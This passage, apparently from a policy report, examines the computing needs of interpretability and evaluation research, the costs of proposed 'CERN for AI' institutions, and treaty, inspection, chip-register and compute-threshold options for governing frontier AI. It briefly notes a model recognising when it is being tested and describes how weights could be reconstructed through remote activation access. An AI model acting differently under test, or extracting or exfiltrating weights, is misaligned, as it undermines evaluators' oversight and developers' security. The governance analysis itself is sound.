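The first part measures how much the rebuilt activations x̂ differ from the originals. The second is a penalty for using many entries, and the constant λ sets its strength. The entries that remain nonzero often correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers identify what an entry corresponds to by looking at the texts that make it large. One entry for a Google model is large on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" in scam emails.

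### What Gemma Scope 2 needed

*Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), describes one of the largest public efforts of this kind. They trained sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight Google models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights, many times the number in the models themselves.

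Both totals are easy to understand from the size of the parts. Suppose a layer's activations are a list of 5,000 numbers and the autoencoder turns them into 262,144 entries. Its two tables then have 2 × 5,000 × 262,144 ≈ 2.6 billion weights, and the researchers trained several autoencoders for every layer. At two bytes per number, the activations take up 10,000 bytes for each token. If a model has 60 layers and researchers record three sets of activations in each, a billion tokens of text produce:

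1 billion × 60 × 3 × 10,000 bytes = 1.8 petabytes

The project's 110 petabytes equal more than three years of data from the LHC's experiments at the rate of its second run. Few universities could store that much, but the computation required is modest. The first *Gemma Scope* (2024) stored about 20 petabytes and used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a little over 20% of the computation that trained GPT-3. That is as much as INTELLECT-1's training run over the internet used, and roughly an 8,000th of Grok 4's. If computation grew in line with storage, the 110-petabyte project needed about five times as much, which is less than a thousandth of Grok 4's run.

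Computing power limits some methods. To follow a concept through a model, researchers can train one tool on all the layers together, but the number of weights in the tool grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues have access to one of the world's largest stocks of chips, yet they trained the version that covers every layer only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. An outside group would therefore struggle to do the same for a frontier model.

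Other methods, such as probes and steering vectors, need much less compute. A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from the activations, for example whether a request is harmful. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders may also become less important, since Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team has given basic research on them a lower priority. And one group can train a set of autoencoders and let everybody else download it, as with a model's weights.

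### A shared instrument with 32 chips

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is probably the closest thing interpretability has to a shared scientific instrument. Northeastern University in Boston runs it with money from the US National Science Foundation, on computers at the University of Illinois. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists NDIF's funding as $9 million.

The hardware is tiny by the standards of AI companies. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200 chips and six servers with four older A40s each, 32 chips in all. They host open-weight models including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion. The smaller Llama models stay in memory, while the largest are loaded when someone needs them.

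A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop, such as recording the activations of layer 40 and setting three of them to zero. The software turns this into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF, which carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the numbers the researcher asked for. Several people can use the same loaded model at once. An experiment may last less than a second, so a university that hosted the model for a few researchers would leave its chips idle most of the time.

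NDIF says the necessary computing is "not practical at institutional scale", which explains why American universities share it. But a second NDIF would be just as useful as the first, and several countries could each afford one. In this respect it resembles the national light sources in physics more than CERN's collider. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only people with an American affiliation or collaborator can currently use its computers, although anyone can run the software for free on their own hardware.

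It would take little money to host much larger models. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fit on three servers with eight H200s apiece. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping them on all year would cost:

24 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $420,000

### Is the obstacle money or permission?

For open-weight models, money and engineering are the main obstacles. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those written since February 2023 used models that score below 40% on the MMLU general-knowledge test. Much better open-weight models were already available. The researchers think many groups avoided them because large models are hard to set up and run, which NDIF should help with.

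*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* similarly argues that universities, journalists and even government testing institutes run out of money for evaluation before they reach any technical limit. This is convincing for universities but less so for governments. A few million dollars a year is a small sum for a ministry, and according to the same article, Britain's AI Security Institute has run agent tests with millions of steps. Developers could also reduce the expense by letting evaluators use their models for free.

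Paying customers get only the public version of a model. Without the developer's consent, they cannot test it before release, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or read its activations. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers.

Evaluators who work inside a company could do more. The company would run the model on its own chips, so the weights would never leave. The evaluators could ask for activations, earlier versions of the model and training records. If the model needed 24 chips, running it for a month would cost about $35,000. The company would still control what the evaluators saw and how long they stayed, and it might want to approve what they published.

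*NDIF resilient ecosystem* proposes instead that researchers run experiments on a model remotely, "without taking custody" of it. A company could offer this for a closed model, but unrestricted access could expose the weights. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights with 8,192 columns, an outsider who can read the input and output for 8,192 independent inputs can solve for every weight. The company would therefore have to check outsiders' experiments and restrict what they could record.

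The newest arrangement is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves".

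In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, and no published deadline covers what they may examine. An auditor who only reads company documents needs no AI chips, and one who tests the models will depend on the company for access. The main obstacle to auditing closed models is therefore getting permission, and a central facility with more chips would not remove it.

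### Can outsiders study smaller models instead?

Outsiders need permission to evaluate closed models because findings on open-weight models often don't hold for them. In the October benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved 17, so a test of Kimi K3 would have greatly understated what Astra can do. Open-weight models may catch up within months, but governments want to know about a dangerous ability before it spreads.

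The evidence on interpretability is less clear. Methods carry over fairly well from small models to large ones, at least within the range researchers have tried. McDougall and colleagues used the same kind of autoencoder on models with 270 million and 27 billion weights. Particular findings may not carry over, because some abilities appear only in larger models. Google DeepMind gives the example of C2S Scale, a model with 27 billion weights that helped find a possible way to treat cancer.

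This objection is a good reason to study large models, but a model with 27 billion weights fits on a single modern chip, and even Kimi K3 needs only about 24 chips. Researchers who doubt that results from small models apply to large ones therefore need a copy of a large model, or permission to use one, much more than they need a frontier cluster.

Large open-weight models can't fully replace closed ones either. Two models of similar size and ability can have different faults because their developers used different data and rewards. A researcher who finds that Kimi K3 recognises when someone is testing it has reason to check Astra for the same behaviour, but someone still has to test Astra to find out whether it does the same.

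Research on how models acquire their behaviour is harder to do outside a developer's cluster. Some of it requires only copies of the weights from different stages of training. The research group EleutherAI published 154 such copies for each of its 16 small Pythia models, and frontier developers could do the same. But to find out whether different data or rewards would have prevented a fault, researchers have to retrain the model with those changes. This takes little compute for small models. If the fault appears only at frontier scale and comes from pre-training, the experiment could require another frontier training run.

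## Would a joint international facility be justified on economic grounds?

Repeating a frontier training run to find the cause of a fault would be a good scientific use of a shared cluster. Most proposals for a joint facility have other aims, and these aims differ so much that evidence for one proposal can count against another.

### Four meanings of one label

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has compared 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name "CERN for AI". According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the institute found four meanings of the name: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure competitive computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. The list comes from a reply that the post's author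 wrote with Claude's help, so the institute's own wording may differ.

Some academics take a joint facility to mean shared computing for university research. Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, dismisses plans for small groups of universities to share computer centres with budgets of $10 million to $100 million, because he thinks such centres are at least a hundred times too small. He points to the Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope as the right scale.

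These aims require different resources. A safety institute needs copies of models, permission to study them and a modest number of chips. University researchers need computing capacity for many separate jobs, and only a frontier laboratory needs a cluster close in size to the largest ever built. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed separate bodies for two of these aims, one to spread access to advanced models and another for safety research. Many later proposals combine the two.

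### A European institution for €31.5 billion

The most detailed budget comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, proposed a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips, and run them for three years:

| Item | Cost |
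|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Interconnect | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff at €500,000 a year each | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The hardware estimate has held up well. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the 400,000 chips equal a million H100s, almost exactly the capacity of Stargate Abilene today. Abilene cost $31 billion, and the first three items in the table come to about $28 billion at $1.15 to the euro. The main error is in the power supply. Juijn and colleagues allowed for 470 MW, but Epoch AI puts Abilene at 824 MW. At their price of €14 million per megawatt, the difference would add €5 billion.

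Juijn and colleagues want the institution to run 3 to 10 research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. They do not want Europe to compete with American companies by using the same methods. They still want a very large cluster, because whichever approach succeeds will have to be scaled up and because access to chips attracts good researchers.

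*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to govern such an institution. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Each would send one political representative to the board. Votes would depend partly on how much a country had invested, unlike at CERN, where each member has one vote. The board would decide strategy and appoint a director, who would run the institution day to day with advice from two panels of experts. Most of the initial money would come from the EU, national governments and companies. Later the institution could also earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare chips.

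The institution's budget would equal a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment*. That comes to €10.5 billion a year, or about $12 billion. Leading AI companies now spend far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate that would exceed that amount in less than four months. OpenAI planned to spend four times the institution's yearly budget on computing in 2026.

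The companies spend much of their money on serving customers, which the institution would mostly leave to others. The plan was generous for research when it came out, since OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024. By 2025 OpenAI was on course to spend $9 billion.

### Merging the frontier projects

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, makes the more radical proposal that companies and countries gradually combine their frontier work in one civilian project. They would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety and agree on how much risk to accept. Only then would they pool computing power and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability, and finally share the benefits around the world.

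Brundage gives no budget. The United States would ideally lead from the start, with early roles for its closest intelligence partners and for countries important to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Brundage hopes every country will eventually join and thinks the members cannot put off the question of China for long.

The project might start with one company committing 1% of its computing power, a second matching it, and the first then raising its commitment to 3%. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. Brundage wants "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities", which could mean public consultation on the rules for AI behaviour, wide approval for risky decisions, and panels of randomly chosen citizens. The project's data centres could be in several places, so the proposal requires a single organisation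 but not a single machine.

### An American project with paying allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) doubts that rivals could share such a project, because frontier AI has military uses and spies would try to steal it. Belfield proposes a partnership among the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme instead of CERN. Allies paid for part of the F-35's development and received contracts and access according to their contributions.

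The American government would make the main decisions. Allies and companies could object or leave, but would probably have no vote. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The partners would start with a pilot cluster, ordering chips a generation ahead, and build a larger one only if the pilot went well. Later, chip makers could sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership, which would draw in private developers without banning their own projects.

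Belfield sets no overall budget, since each generation would need a new decision, but estimates what each would cost in 2023 dollars. The figures from GPT-5 onwards are predictions:

| Generation | Training computation (FLOP) | Date | Cost of the run | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2019 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 2020 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
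| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2022 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | 10²⁶–10²⁷ | 2025 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | 10²⁷–10²⁸ | 2028 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2030 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | 9 × 10²⁹ | after 2030 | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion |

GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, about two years earlier than Belfield expected. Its training run was the predicted size, probably 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the cost of the Abilene site is within the predicted range for a cluster. The run itself probably cost less than predicted. The chips used to train Astra would make up about a quarter of Abilene today, or $7.6 billion of the site's cost. If the owner writes that off over five years and pays for power and staff, a run of 100 to 180 days costs $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion.

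The next row matters most for a joint facility. Belfield thinks the largest companies could perhaps pay hundreds of billions of dollars for a cluster, but they would be "betting the company". A trillion-dollar cluster would probably need government support.

### What Europe has done

Europe already pools money for supercomputers through EuroHPC, which *Compute for Good* describes as a partnership of the European Commission, 35 countries and three private organisations. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in its eight machines. Most were older models with roughly a third of an H100's peak speed, so all the chips together equalled about 14,000 H100s, or 1% of Colossus 2 today. The Commission was adding €800 million over three years for AI equipment, while Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion a quarter.

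The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a European competition for developers of large models, offers up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. On the 2024 machines, that would be about 350 H100-equivalents:

350 × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.1 million chip-hours

DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC has since added faster machines, so the prize may be worth several times as much computing. But even ten times as much would be less than a tenth of what Grok 4's run used. The prize is enough to train a useful open-weight model, though not a frontier one.

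The Commission also plans "AI gigafactories", a series of large computing centres across Europe, and a programme called RAISE for AI in science. It has described its initiatives as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse it of "playing with words". They regard the science plan as largely a bundle of calls for research proposals, and they list six features that made CERN successful:

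- Governments created it by treaty.
- It is independent of industry, of any single country and of the Commission, and takes only public money.
- Each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its council.
- Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
- It brings people, money and equipment together in one place.
- Researchers from all its members work there for a time and take what they learn home.

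This is a fair criticism of the name, but only the fifth feature has much to do with the machine. Even there, Hoos and Irgens want to gather scientists as well as equipment. If most frontier research fits on part of a cluster, having computing centres in several countries is not a serious fault. The lack of a permanent research organisation to use them is a bigger problem. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* proposes one, with a central hub for researchers and computing, and links to groups elsewhere.

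The Centre's plan also fails some of CAIRNE's tests. It would take private money, put only political representatives on its board and use an EU legal form instead of a new treaty, mainly to save time. CERN itself no longer fully meets the public-money test, because private donors have pledged money for its next collider.

### Is the machine too expensive for one buyer?

Supporters of a European institution say it would cost more than any European country or company could afford. They are probably right that none would pay for it alone. At €10.5 billion a year, the project would cost more than 30 times what Germany now pays CERN. But Amazon's New Carlisle site cost $39 billion, more than the institution's whole three-year budget, so at least one company can afford a project of this size. Europe would be pooling money to join an existing market, whereas CERN's members pool it for a collider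 that nobody else is building.

Pooling could still be worthwhile if the market is profitable or dependence on foreign suppliers is dangerous. Two economists doubt that the market is profitable. *The smart second mover*, by Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo, calls joining the race "a costly mistake" for Europe, citing energy prices two to three times as high as America's and the lack of an established technology industry. Their later essay, *Three theses on AI value capture*, argues that model developers are in a weak position because their customers can switch instantly while their main suppliers are monopolies. They expect much of the profit to go to chip companies and to businesses that use AI.

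DoorDash says it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, which supports the point about switching. But Anthropic's revenue is running at $67 billion a year, so developers are earning a great deal, whether or not that will cover their commitments.

Juijn and colleagues answer that a small investment is the riskier choice, because in a "winner-takes-most market" an inferior model may find almost no users. The popularity of open-weight models that are months behind the frontier is evidence against this. Their argument that a failed institution could rent out its chips is stronger, but the chips would lose value quickly. And if governments can rent out the machine so easily, they can also rent one instead of building it. SpaceX charges Anthropic $15 billion a year for capacity at its Colossus sites, not much more than the European institution's yearly budget. Juijn and colleagues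 reject renting from foreign companies because Europe would remain dependent on them, but this is an argument about security of supply and would hold even if clusters were cheap.

Speed is another problem. CERN took five years to found, while the record capacity of a single AI site doubles about every seven months. If this growth continued for two years, a site as large as Abilene that opened at the end of that period would have only a sixteenth of the record capacity.

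The cost argument would be much stronger for the clusters in the last rows of Belfield's table. If the price of the record site keeps rising at its recent rate, perhaps no company will pay for one alone in 2028. The European plan, with only about $28 billion for hardware and buildings, would be far too small by then. Belfield's partnership could be large enough. Belfield argues that lenders might charge less if several governments shared the debt, and that the partnership could also attract private money. But if companies would provide much of the money anyway, governments might need only to guarantee loans or promise to buy computing time.

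Belfield also says that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if developers found better ways to split training between sites. Belfield cited an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train on scattered machines. A newer method from Google DeepMind caused almost no slowdown in tests on models of up to 12 billion weights. If that holds at frontier scale, allies could each build part of the cluster at home and connect the parts. They would still have to share the cost, but would not all have to pay for a site in the United States. Belfield prefers one site for security as well as efficiency, so the security argument would remain.

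### Paying for the same work several times

Several companies now train similar models and keep their methods secret. A merged project would need to make each discovery only once. Suppose five laboratories each spend $10 billion a year on research computing, and half of each one's work duplicates the other four's. Together they spend $50 billion. One project could do the shared half once for $5 billion and the rest for $25 billion, a total of $30 billion, which would save 40%.

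Nobody outside the companies knows how much of each other's work they repeat. Brundage observes that one company's new capabilities often surprise the others, which suggests that their knowledge only partly overlaps. Merging only the final runs would save little. Four fewer runs like Astra's would save about $2 billion to $3 billion, a small part of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on computing in 2026.

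Duplication also has benefits. When GPT-4.5 was disappointing for coding, customers could use Claude. DeepSeek and Magic had strong reasons to look for cheaper methods because they were competing with richer laboratories. A single project would have no rival to expose its mistakes or limit its prices. Belfield acknowledges that going from about four frontier projects to one could stifle different approaches and create more bureaucracy. Governments could regulate prices, as they do for electricity networks, but it is much harder to make a company innovate through regulation.

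A new European laboratory would increase duplication, because the American companies would carry on as before. Only a merger such as the one Brundage proposes, or the last stages of Belfield's partnership, would reduce it. Anyone who defends a joint facility on these grounds therefore has to explain how the existing projects would close or join. The savings do not require a single machine, since merged companies could keep using all their present sites.

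### Research that companies leave undone

Companies have little reason to pay for findings that their competitors can use for free. Juijn and colleagues add that companies tend to copy one another, so approaches with a high risk of failure get little money even if they might make AI safer. Chatham House notes that no single global institution promotes or carries out research on safer AI.

This is a good argument for public funding, and would apply even if anyone could afford a frontier cluster. But it is a weak argument for a single centre, because evaluation and most interpretability research need only a tiny part of such a cluster. Ten research programmes sharing the European institution's chips equally would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents each. The programmes could work just as well at ten sites, though researchers might learn less from one another.

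Baldi's objection to small university clusters holds for frontier models but not for most other work. At DeepSeek's published price, $100 million would pay for about 18 training runs like DeepSeek-V3's. That is enough to compare different data or rewards on large models, which most universities cannot do now. Repeating a run like Astra's with one change would cost more than $500 million. Governments might want to do this a few times, and they could share the cost. They could rent the large cluster they would need for several months.

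There may be other reasons not to pool this research. Frazier, in *Prioritizing international AI research*, concludes from CERN's unusual history that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice. Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research done by others. Such a body would not need a training cluster.

### Guarding the weights

A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, so every additional project at the frontier is another target. If five projects each had a 5% chance of a successful theft in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be:

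1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A single project with the same protection would have a 5% chance of a breach, and could spend more on guards and vetting. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 was secure enough to reliably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a capable foreign state. Brundage argues that the best security engineer in the field now protects only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model.

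These advantages would remain even if training could be split between many sites, provided that one organisation protected every site. But a merged project would be a more valuable target, and a thief who got in could take everybody's discoveries. Brundage would limit the damage by dividing the secrets among separate teams, though this would make it harder for the teams to help one another. Belfield admits that strict vetting and windowless, sealed offices would also put off some researchers.

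Belfield would let licensed companies in each member country hold copies of the weights to run the models, which would add more sites to guard. Keeping the weights at the original site would be safer, but that site would then have to serve every user. Governments could also require separate companies to adopt the same protections. Brundage recommends the highest level of security for frontier models even without a joint project.

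### Would one project end the race?

Competition gives companies a reason to release models before testing them properly. Brundage thinks a merged project with a large lead could slow down when its safety research fell behind. Everyone would benefit, and no company can get this benefit by slowing down alone, so this is an economic argument as well as a safety one.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the new laboratory proposed in the European plans would probably be two or three generations behind and have little effect on safety. It says a real merger would help, but that the heads of the leading companies would never agree to one. Brundage replies to similar doubts that members could start with small commitments, and that companies might prefer a merger to strict regulation or nationalisation. Competition law might also be an obstacle to a merger, and Brundage expects that governments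 would have to grant special permission.

The size of the lead would depend on who stayed out. In December 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, the five largest American developers were using 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If all but OpenAI had merged, they would have had 4.4 million against OpenAI's 1.7 million, or 2.6 times as much. With frontier runs growing fivefold a year, that is a lead of:

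ln 2.6 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.6 years

That is a lead of about seven months, and copying or distillation would shorten it. If SpaceXAI had been the only company to stay out, the lead would have been about 16 months. Brundage accepts that outsiders would limit how long the project could pause, but expects the project to get more from its chips because it would have more of the best researchers.

Several companies can each build a frontier cluster, so a merger would end the race only if nearly all of them joined and nobody replaced them. If training instead required one indivisible machine that nobody could afford alone, a joint project would end the race automatically, because no one outside it could compete. Belfield proposes giving the partnership first claim on the best chips, which would make frontier clusters scarce through policy.

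## What does each answer imply for international rules and institutions?

The success of a policy like Belfield's depends on how far developers can divide a training run. If a frontier run needs one site and one owner, governments can govern a few visible sites through treaties, inspections or joint ownership. If one owner can spread the run over many sites, rules have to cover companies and their stocks of chips. If many independent owners can train a frontier model together, governments have to rely more on rules about release and use, and on defences against misuse.

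### Inspecting a few large sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency on the same pattern. It would set safety standards for frontier training, check that countries and companies follow them, and help its members share in the benefits.

If every frontier run had to take place on a single campus, the agency would know where to look. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than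 people at every mental task. Epoch AI already tracks such sites using satellite images and permits, even though it has no power to inspect them.

Knowing what the chips are doing is harder, because a data centre that trains models looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Based on the earlier estimate of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five hours if its software could keep every chip busy. An inspector who came once a year could count the chips but would learn little about how they were used.

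Belfield describes how an auditor could look for undeclared training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with such a run. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access until chips contain tamper-resistant monitoring, which they expect to take two to five years to develop.

Governments and companies may resist inspections. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its inspection model. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose trade secrets. AI companies also have secrets to protect, so Belfield suggests that inspectors check only a random sample of chips or racks in the largest clusters for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

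To enforce the agency's standards, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would stop exporting large numbers of the best AI chips to any country that did not meet the standards. This could work better than export controls on nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled nuclear goods, but for many of the steps in making an AI chip, only one to three companies can do the work. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot protect itself for long by stockpiling them.

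Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, existing export controls and the fear of spying. Such an agency could check on Britain or Japan, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other. Scher and colleagues would have those two countries run the system together from the start, each with a veto.

### Would an exclusive project need a ban on its rivals?

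Governments could also own the single site jointly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a reason to have only one frontier project: each additional developer may bring large safety and security risks. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require cloud companies to block them.

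CERN has never needed a ban on rival projects. Its convention does not stop anyone from building a competing collider, and the United States was building a larger one while CERN's members were still planning the LHC. An exclusive AI project would need a ban because it differs from CERN in other ways.

The cost of a collider deters most potential rivals, and the rest have little reason to build one because CERN is open to outside researchers. Ellis, in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), counts some 12,000 of them from over 100 countries working on CERN projects, and thinks that avoiding military research was crucial to CERN becoming a global centre.

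The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would keep sensitive computers off the internet, threaten scientists with prison for leaking information, and vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Members would receive a share of the benefits, but a country or company that didn't join would have a strong reason to build its own cluster, and several companies already have one.

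If a frontier cluster cost more than anyone could pay alone, the price would do the work of the ban, but only at the frontier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in:

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that they would have to lower their limit over time, so their ban would reach smaller and smaller clusters.

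Only exclusive projects include the ban. The European institution that the Centre for Future Generations proposes could operate alongside the American companies. An exclusive project could be spread across several sites, since Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. One organisation would still have to control them all, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* expresses doubt that such a body could build technology powerful enough to affect international stability while also keeping that technology from spreading.

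Belfield has proposed combining a joint facility with an inspection agency. As summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a page about a research grant, the facility would train frontier models and the agency would supervise the sharing of the resulting models. Countries would have to commit to safe practices before they could import large numbers of chips. Belfield compares the facility to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. The comparison is weaker when it comes to detecting theft, because inspectors can weigh uranium to check that none is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place.

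A critic on the forum LessWrong supports inspections but opposes joint laboratories, arguing that AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from a lack of research. The critic proposes that governments first agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, then create an agency to verify compliance. The ozone treaties developed in a similar order, with a general convention first and detailed limits later.

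Inspection is the more practical plan while several companies are competing, because inspectors can visit all of them, while an exclusive project would have to absorb them or shut them down. Chatham House adds that a joint laboratory without the best models would depend on companies for information, unless the law required them to share it, as safety rules do in aerospace. But inspectors can only enforce a limit they can measure, and developers often discover what a model can do after training it.

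### Following companies and chips

Once a company can train one model across several sites, rules that apply to individual sites can fail to cover the run. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that policy debates confuse this kind of training with training by many independent owners. They warn that both kinds weaken rules that rely on spotting large sites, but they expect the largest companies to keep their lead. Looser synchronisation lets developers use chips differently but doesn't reduce the number they need, and a rich company can quickly adopt any useful method that a volunteer network invents.

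Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* is more reassuring, citing two computing policy researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think such fears are exaggerated. Only around a dozen companies own enough capacity for a frontier run, even counting all their sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of computing. The article's main caveat is that reinforcement learning might one day make both large buildings and special cables unnecessary.

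Rules for this case have to apply to companies, both the one that trains the model and the one that owns the chips. Google owns none of the five largest sites, so an inspector who visited only those would miss one of the world's largest users of AI chips. Anthropic would barely appear in a register of data centre owners because it rents almost all its computing capacity.

National regulators could do most of the regulating and share a register of chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. Each advanced chip would have a unique number, and the register would record the chip's transfers from the factory until its destruction.

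Chips could also help to verify their location by replying to a coded message from a server, which times the reply. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 km of the server.

The register would have gaps. Belfield's six companies don't include Huawei, whose output is tiny next to Nvidia's but growing faster. A government could keep its own secret project off the register. Even if regulators knew where every chip was, they would still need company records or inspections to find out which model each one was training.

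### What compute thresholds assume

Two laws already place duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about dangerous incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

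Training FLOP is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. Belfield would prefer in principle to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but accepts a FLOP limit because tests of those abilities often come too late. A high limit also spares small developers the paperwork.

The table compares the two laws with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The costs are what a run at each limit would cost at DeepSeek-V3's price per operation:

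| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, any training | 10²² | $17,000 | approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10²³ | $170,000 | ban |
| Draft treaty, new models | 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | $17 million | testing, security and incident reports |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $170 million | public reports and incident reports |

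Both laws count a model's total training computation, wherever it takes place. A company that splits a run between Ohio and Georgia has the same duties as one that trains on a single campus. But they rely on there being a developer who knows the total and is responsible for the model. A loose network of volunteers might have no such developer, and if it had little revenue, it would be exempt from SB 53's strictest duty. The question hasn't arisen so far, because Covenant-72B's training run over the internet used only a twentieth of the computation that would meet the EU's threshold.

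Fixed compute limits also become outdated as training runs grow and as better methods let developers train capable models without reaching the limits. In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as larger than any training run yet carried out, but GPT-6 Astra probably used 10 to 30 times as much. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor turned into a strong coding model, was trained with little more than half the compute at which the EU's limit is set.

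### American agreements with developers

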